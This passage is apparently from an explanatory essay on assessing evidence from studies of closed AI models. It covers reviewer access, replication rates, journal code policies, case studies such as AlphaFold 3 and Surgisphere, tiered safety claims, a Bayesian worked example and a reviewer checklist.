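A reviewer's judgement means more if the reviewer chose the material. Suppose 100 of the invented study's 2,000 answers have the wrong label, and the reviewer has time to read 60. If the developer picks the 60, all of them may be fine. If the reviewer draws them at random, the chance of missing every mislabelled answer is about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

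A reviewer should also be able to interview any employee who worked on the study, with no one else from the developer present. The reviewer should ask open questions, such as "What else did you try?", because Meta's researchers tended to answer exactly the question they were asked.

Like a certifier, a reviewer needs a deadline for the developer's checks, and also the right to publish without approval once that deadline passes. SecureBio's work at Anthropic may be excellent, but as long as it needs permission to publish, readers can't tell whether a review is favourable because of what SecureBio found or because a less favourable one would not have been approved. The right should also cover the reviewer's own summary of the conclusions, because the developer will probably publish one too.

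The reviewer's report should mark each redaction, as a certifier's report would. For the invented study, an entry might read "Table of settings, row 17: layer number removed as a trade secret; no effect on the count of 40". If the developer objects even to such entries, the reviewer can at least state whether the missing information would change the conclusion, as METR and Redwood did on the first page of their report.

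Payment is harder to resolve, because someone has to fund the work. METR avoids taking money from the companies it assesses, and can afford to. It reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Smaller groups may be unable to refuse developers' money. A reviewer should disclose fees, free computing, and any other business with the developer. Disclosure doesn't remove the influence, and a reviewer who takes no money may still hold back criticism to be invited again. The multi-study agreement suggested for certifiers would ease that pressure.

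For an important finding, a second reviewer should work separately, as the York and Oregon teams did with Medtronic's trial data. The METR and Redwood investigators worked as one team, so they shared the same reading of "PHASEONE" and used the same AI model for their analysis. A second team with a different model might have corrected the first error sooner, or found that Sol's summaries were too charitable.

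### When a developer stops letting reviewers in

Even good terms are of little use if the developer can leave the reviewer out next time. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but did not get this one, although similar American organisations did. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the report on 9 September.

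Anthropic gave no public reason. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same report. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. This was unconfirmed but had some basis, since in June the US had temporarily barred foreigners from using two other Anthropic models.

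At that point the British government could say that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. This was the second time in a month for Anthropic.

Vilhuber's threat of entry works only while the developer expects a reviewer to come in. The hypothetical team's agreement should therefore name a substitute reviewer in the developer's country, in case export rules exclude the first one. It should also require the developer to announce and explain any refusal, so that readers don't assume a reviewer looked and found nothing wrong.

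## Judging whether the evidence meets normal scientific standards

The hypothetical team might support its 90% figure with a certifier's report, a log and a successful test on open-weight models, or it might offer no evidence beyond its own statement. To judge how much evidence is enough, we need to know what scientists accept in fields where no company controls the material being studied.

### How often published findings hold up

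*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reported attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers if each paper counts equally. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples don't explain the failures. Effects were usually weaker in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 originally.

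This doesn't mean that half of the papers are false. Tyner and colleagues judged replication success by 13 methods, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method. They also tried to replicate only positive results. Luck makes some positive results look stronger than they are, so effects should shrink somewhat on a second attempt.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, a companion study by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, measured how often re-runs succeed. It sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, but the authors' data were available for only 24%. For some of the others, the researchers rebuilt the dataset from its original sources. They assessed 145 papers in all and reproduced 53% exactly and 72% at least approximately, defined as within 15% of the original effects.

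| What the analysts had | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Only the sources from which to rebuild the data | 11% | 38% |

For about three in four of these papers, another researcher could not have begun a re-run from the original data. If the developer in the invented study keeps the files and gives a certifier access, the team's result will be easier to re-run than most papers in the sample. The percentages come from older research on human behaviour, so they show what scientists tolerate but can't predict how classifier studies will do.

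### What conferences and journals ask for

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires a completed checklist with every paper. ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the main conferences on language technology. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, sets out its rules in *Our Code Policy* and *Research data policy*.

| | What authors normally provide | What happens if something is closed |
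|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | "Some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" | Other researchers should still have some path to reproducing or verifying the results |
| ACL Rolling Review | Enough detail to repeat the experiments | Reviewers ask whether the authors justify withholding code or data, and whether reviewers at least can see them |
| *Nature* journals | Code for the peer reviewers | Authors state whether code and data are available and on what conditions |

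None of these rules requires every reader to be able to re-run a study. The NeurIPS wording on closed models suits a restricted environment best because it allows limited access, such as access for registered users. An agreement that lets a journal send in a certifier would meet that standard. An arrangement in which the developer alone decides whom to admit probably wouldn't, and the American Economic Association generally rejects such arrangements for economic data.

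These rules are also fairly weak. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer and doesn't let reviewers reject a paper just for missing code, unless the code is central to the contribution. NeurIPS (2026) also tells reviewers of evaluations and datasets that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* accepts a justified "no" too, but authors who systematically leave out both the information and the justification face rejection without review.

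The conferences ask for more openness about failed attempts. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to watch for a "best" result from an unknown number of trials. In its checklist, it asks authors to report the results of their search for good settings and not to tune those settings on the test items except in special circumstances. NeurIPS asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed runs left out of the paper.

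The hypothetical team's summary table would not meet normal scientific standards even if the model were open, because it reports only the best of 40 scores. The team could fix the reporting by asking the developer's reviewer to release the other 39, but it would still need new test items to get an unbiased score.

Certifiers also have a place to publish now that NeurIPS has made reproducibility research an official track, starting in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the track is open to studies that confirm, partly replicate or fail to reproduce earlier results. A certifier who gets 1,796 instead of 1,800 could therefore submit that result, although few journals have traditionally wanted such papers.

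### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

In May 2024, *Nature* departed from its normal practice by publishing Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them. The paper described the algorithm step by step, and outsiders could try the model on a website that limited daily use and the choice of molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it.

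Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter protesting *Nature*'s decision to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. The journal's editors defended the decision, partly because companies do much of the world's research and peer review makes some of it public. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024, for non-commercial use, with the weights available to academics on application. By then other groups, including Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery, had built similar models with the help of the published description.

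AlphaFold 3's predictions were easier to check than the invented team's 90%, because a biologist can determine a protein's structure in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction, whoever owns the model. But the paper's main accuracy claims rested on a comparison with rival programs, which was much harder to test until the code came out six months after publication. *Nature* could have asked for a certifier's report in the meantime.

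### Whether a result counts before peers can re-run it

Some researchers don't consider a result scientific evidence until peers can re-run it. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argues most fully for a similar view. She calls a model open only if people can download it, run it offline and share it after the provider stops offering it, and if its makers document the training data for each version. Many open-weight models would fail the last condition.

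Rogers's main concern is that nobody can tell what a finding about a closed model means. ChatGPT surprised people by playing chess, though badly. If its training text contained many chess games, its ability is hardly surprising, and we learn more about the text than about language models. Other researchers also can't rule out that the model saw the test questions in training, or that the company's software changed the prompts. If researchers report a failure, the company may fix that one case, perhaps before the paper appears, without fixing the underlying cause.

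Although her argument is broader, she proposes only that reviewers should not insist that authors compare their work with a closed model. She accepts that such a model can prove that a level of performance is possible, and considers independent study of commercial systems necessary. ACL Rolling Review now gives reviewers similar advice, that they may ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim.

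Other critics also stop short of a ban. Spirling (2023), in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, warns that models can change or disappear between studies. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, ask researchers to justify using proprietary models. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, describe "risks" in psychology and recommend open models and standard reporting. Michaelov and colleagues also allow exceptions.

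A strict rule would be hard to defend because it would discard most of the papers Miske and colleagues sampled. It also treats evidence as all or nothing. A restricted environment with a frozen snapshot addresses some of Rogers's objections, but not the one about undisclosed training data. She mentions frozen versions as a possible remedy, but doubts that companies have much incentive to keep them.

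Open tests also have a drawback, because developers can train later models on published questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends treating test data as leaked once someone has shared it online or sent it to a model. The paper favors robust tests over reproducible ones if researchers have to choose, and recommends repeatable procedures in place of fixed question sets. The invented team could publish its recipe for writing questions and let every later team write new ones. But a certifier would still need the original questions to check the 1,800.

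### The dispute over a breast-cancer model

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health and other institutions reported in *Nature* that their model read mammograms better than radiologists. On American data, it reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. They published the paper without the model's code.

That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They listed settings needed to rebuild the model that the paper had left out, and argued that the lack of code and detail undermined the paper's scientific value. McKinney and colleagues replied that much of the code depended on Google's internal tools and that unrestricted release of a diagnostic system could put patients at risk. They also published an addendum describing their methods in more detail.

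Both sides had a point, partly because the paper made two kinds of claim. Another team would have to rebuild the model to learn whether the training method works, and the missing settings matter a great deal for that. But a hospital could test whether this particular model outperforms radiologists by running it on its own mammograms, without seeing any code. McKinney and colleagues' reasons for withholding the code don't rule out this second test, because Google could have kept the software and let an independent hospital supply the images.

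The same distinction matters for the invented study. Publishing the classifier's code is easy but doesn't help much without the model, so a developer that releases the code but refuses to admit a certifier is still withholding the more important part.

### Relying on instruments that few people can use

A common reply to the critics is that science has long depended on instruments that most scientists can't use. Nobody can build a second Large Hadron Collider to check a result from the first. Particle physicists dealt with this by building two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the same ring. The detectors have different designs, and each has its own team of about 3,000 scientists.

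On 4 July 2012, both teams announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Each had a signal of about five standard deviations. If there were no particle, chance would produce a signal that strong only about once in 3.5 million experiments.

Two teams can also be misled together. In December 2015, both saw slightly more pairs of photons than expected at about 750 GeV, a possible sign of another new particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, but it had disappeared by August 2016, after the detectors had collected several times more data. ATLAS's signal had been about 3.6 standard deviations at that one energy, but only about 2 after its team allowed for all the other energies where a bump could have appeared. The invented team has to make the same kind of allowance for its 40 settings.

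Physicists trust the collider's results because a second team can contradict the first with separate equipment, so the example doesn't justify trusting experts just because they have access. ATLAS and CMS share the accelerator and some simulation software, but CERN, the laboratory that runs it, has no commercial stake in what they find. The laboratory's main experiments also publish much of their data after several years, so outsiders can eventually do their own analyses. The invented study has one team, and its custodian has a product to sell. Adding a second team that works separately, as the York and Oregon teams did, would bring the study closer to how the collider experiments work.

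Closed instruments are also common in other fields, but that doesn't make them reliable. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes ecologists who use language models and satellite products whose processing they can't fully check, and presents this as making findings harder to interpret and verify.

### Surgisphere and data that nobody had seen

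The Surgisphere case shows what can happen when even a paper's authors rely on someone else's word about the data. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients, supposedly from 671 hospitals. It linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and within days the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

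Outsiders had no access to the records, but they noticed that the published totals looked wrong. For example, the study reported more deaths in its Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded by that date. The other three authors then commissioned an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing confidentiality agreements with its clients. The three withdrew the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

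The invented team is in a better position than those three authors because it recorded the activations itself. The academics in Meta's election studies were somewhere in between, since they watched Meta's staff analyse the data but never held it themselves. After the three authors' case, *The Lancet* began requiring more than one author to have accessed and verified the data. In partnerships between academics and companies, at least one of those authors must be an academic. A journal could adopt this rule for closed-model studies with very little effort.

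Confidentiality was an ordinary reason for Surgisphere to give. Drug companies and statistical offices often give it, usually honestly. Surgisphere's case differed because it would not let any independent reviewer examine the full data in confidence. A developer has a reasonable case for not publishing activations, but if it also refuses to show them to any certifier, it is asking for the kind of trust that *The Lancet* gave Surgisphere.

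### Grading a claim by who can examine it

A third approach is to accept findings from closed models but limit the conclusions to what outsiders have been able to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Their rules would cover published claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. These claims can affect decisions about release and regulation, yet the supporting material is often unavailable, whereas an ordinary image-recognition result usually comes with code, weights and a fixed test set.

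Authors would list each safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| T1, public | Anyone, because the authors publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| T2, controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
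| T3, restricted | No outsider, even in confidence | Context only, not a decision to release a model |

Claims in the same paper can have different tiers. If the invented team also tested its classifier on a public model, that result could be T1. The figure of 1,800 on the closed model could be T2 if a panel or auditor can examine the evidence. A developer's statement that it has seen no deception in 90 days of customer use would be T3 if the conversations have to stay private. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "right-scaling" for limiting a claim like this last one to what the accessible evidence can support.

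Their rules probably wouldn't cover the 90% figure, because it only describes how a classifier performed. They would apply if the paper concluded that the classifier makes the model safe to release. This distinction is sensible, because a wrong conclusion about safety could do much more damage than a wrong performance figure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to object that dangerous material must stay secret, and reply that a small panel can read it in confidence. To limit conflicts of interest, the panel would consist of unaffiliated academics and staff from government AI institutes. Members would serve three-year terms and stay out of any case involving a collaborator from the past five years. During the pilot, the panel would review at most five papers per conference cycle, so most authors would face only the checklist.

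Another objection is that companies can avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but developers already publish many of their most important safety claims in their own reports, which no conference reviews. NeurIPS could raise the standard for its papers without much effect on those reports.

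The tiers also record who could examine the evidence, not what they found. The invented team's work could receive the same T2 label whether a panel read its table or a certifier re-ran all 40 settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the Association for Computing Machinery's badges, which distinguish between available material, reviewed material and validated results. A label for restricted research should make the same distinction and name each check with its result.

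### A calculation with assumed numbers

A list of passed checks is hard to turn into a level of confidence, but Bayes' rule gives a rough way to do it. A reviewer starts with the odds that a claim is true. For each new piece of evidence, the reviewer multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The claim in this example is that the invented team's classifier detects deception, and not just the instruction to lie. **The numbers below are illustrative assumptions.** Before the study, a peer gives the claim a one in three chance of being true, or odds of 1:2. The peer considers the published result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A re-run would succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, because a team can misinterpret a correctly calculated result. An outside replication would succeed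 70% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false.

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | | 0.5 | 33% |
| Published result | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Passed re-run | 0.95 / 0.6 ≈ 1.58 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Successful outside replication | 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 | 16.6 | 94% |

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. For the last row:

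16.6 / 17.6 ≈ 0.94

A passed re-run adds only 10 percentage points, but a failed one would be much more informative. A true claim fails 5% of the time and a false one 40%, so the odds would fall to

1.5 × 0.05 / 0.4 ≈ 0.19, or 16%

A re-run is therefore worth doing mainly because it might fail. If the re-run passed but the outside replication failed, the probability would drop from 70% to 44%.

The assumptions are roughly in line with the measured rates. Under them, about 81% of re-runs pass, while Miske and colleagues reproduced 75% of papers exactly and 88% at least approximately when they had both data and code. About 52% of replications succeed after a passed re-run, close to the 49% that Tyner and colleagues found. But many other combinations of assumptions would give the same totals, and the rates for classifier studies may differ from those in social science.

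### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Changed assumption | After the re-run | After the replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 94% |
| The starting odds are 1:9 | 35% | 79% |
| The published result is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true | 54% | 89% |
| A false claim passes a re-run 90% of the time | 61% | 92% |
| A false claim replicates 35% of the time | 70% | 83% |
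| A false claim replicates as often as a true one | 70% | 70% |

The starting odds have a large effect on the final figure, and two reasonable peers could easily disagree about them. The third row might apply if the team had tried hundreds of settings and reported only the best one. The re-run assumption makes little difference to the final figure.

The last row describes a replication that repeats the original mistake. Suppose the original classifier detects the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. If the outside team uses the same questions and labels on an open-weight model, its classifier will probably detect the instruction too, and the matching result will add no evidence that either classifier detects lying.

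Multiplying the factors also assumes that each check adds new information. Once one certifier's re-run has passed, a second re-run of the same package on the same snapshot is almost certain to pass too, whether or not the claim is true, so ten certificates from identical re-runs provide little more evidence than one. Multiplying by 1.58 again for the second pass would wrongly raise the probability from 70% to 79%.

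The 10% figure may be too low for false claims that pass a re-run. These claims mostly have faults in their method, not their arithmetic, and faults in method are more likely to carry over to another team's study. If such claims replicate 15% of the time, the final probability is 92%, so the effect is smaller than that of a fault both teams share.

The calculation also assumes that the outside model is a fair test of the closed one. If a true claim would replicate only 40% of the time on a small open-weight model, a successful replication would still raise the probability that the claim is true from 70% to about 90%, but a failed one would lower it only to 61%.

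The 94% can help peers identify why they disagree, but nobody should quote it as the probability that an actual finding is true. If one peer arrives at 94% and another at 70%, they can work out whether they disagree about the starting odds or about whether the replication was independent.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can put these questions to the authors of any study done in a restricted environment:

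1. **What does the paper claim?** "The classifier was right on 1,800 of 2,000 items" needs less support than "the classifier detects deception", and much less than "the model is safe to release".
2. **What ran?** Ask for the snapshot's hash, the system prompt and filters, and whether customers use the same version.
3. **Who saw the data?** At least one author with no stake in the model should have examined the underlying files directly.
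4. **How many attempts were there?** The count should include discarded question sets and labelling rules as well as settings, and the authors should say which items they used to choose the winner.
5. **Who else can get in?** Ask for the rules for admitting a certifier, the date until which the custodian will keep the snapshot, and whether the custodian can refuse.
6. **What have others found?** The paper should report each re-run and replication, including failures, and say who paid for it.
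7. **Could one mistake explain every success?** Look for shared questions, labels, code or software.
8. **What did the custodian withhold?** The authors should list each omission and say whether it could change the conclusion.

If nobody outside the developer and the team can examine the evidence, the reviewer should ask for a narrower claim before recommending rejection.
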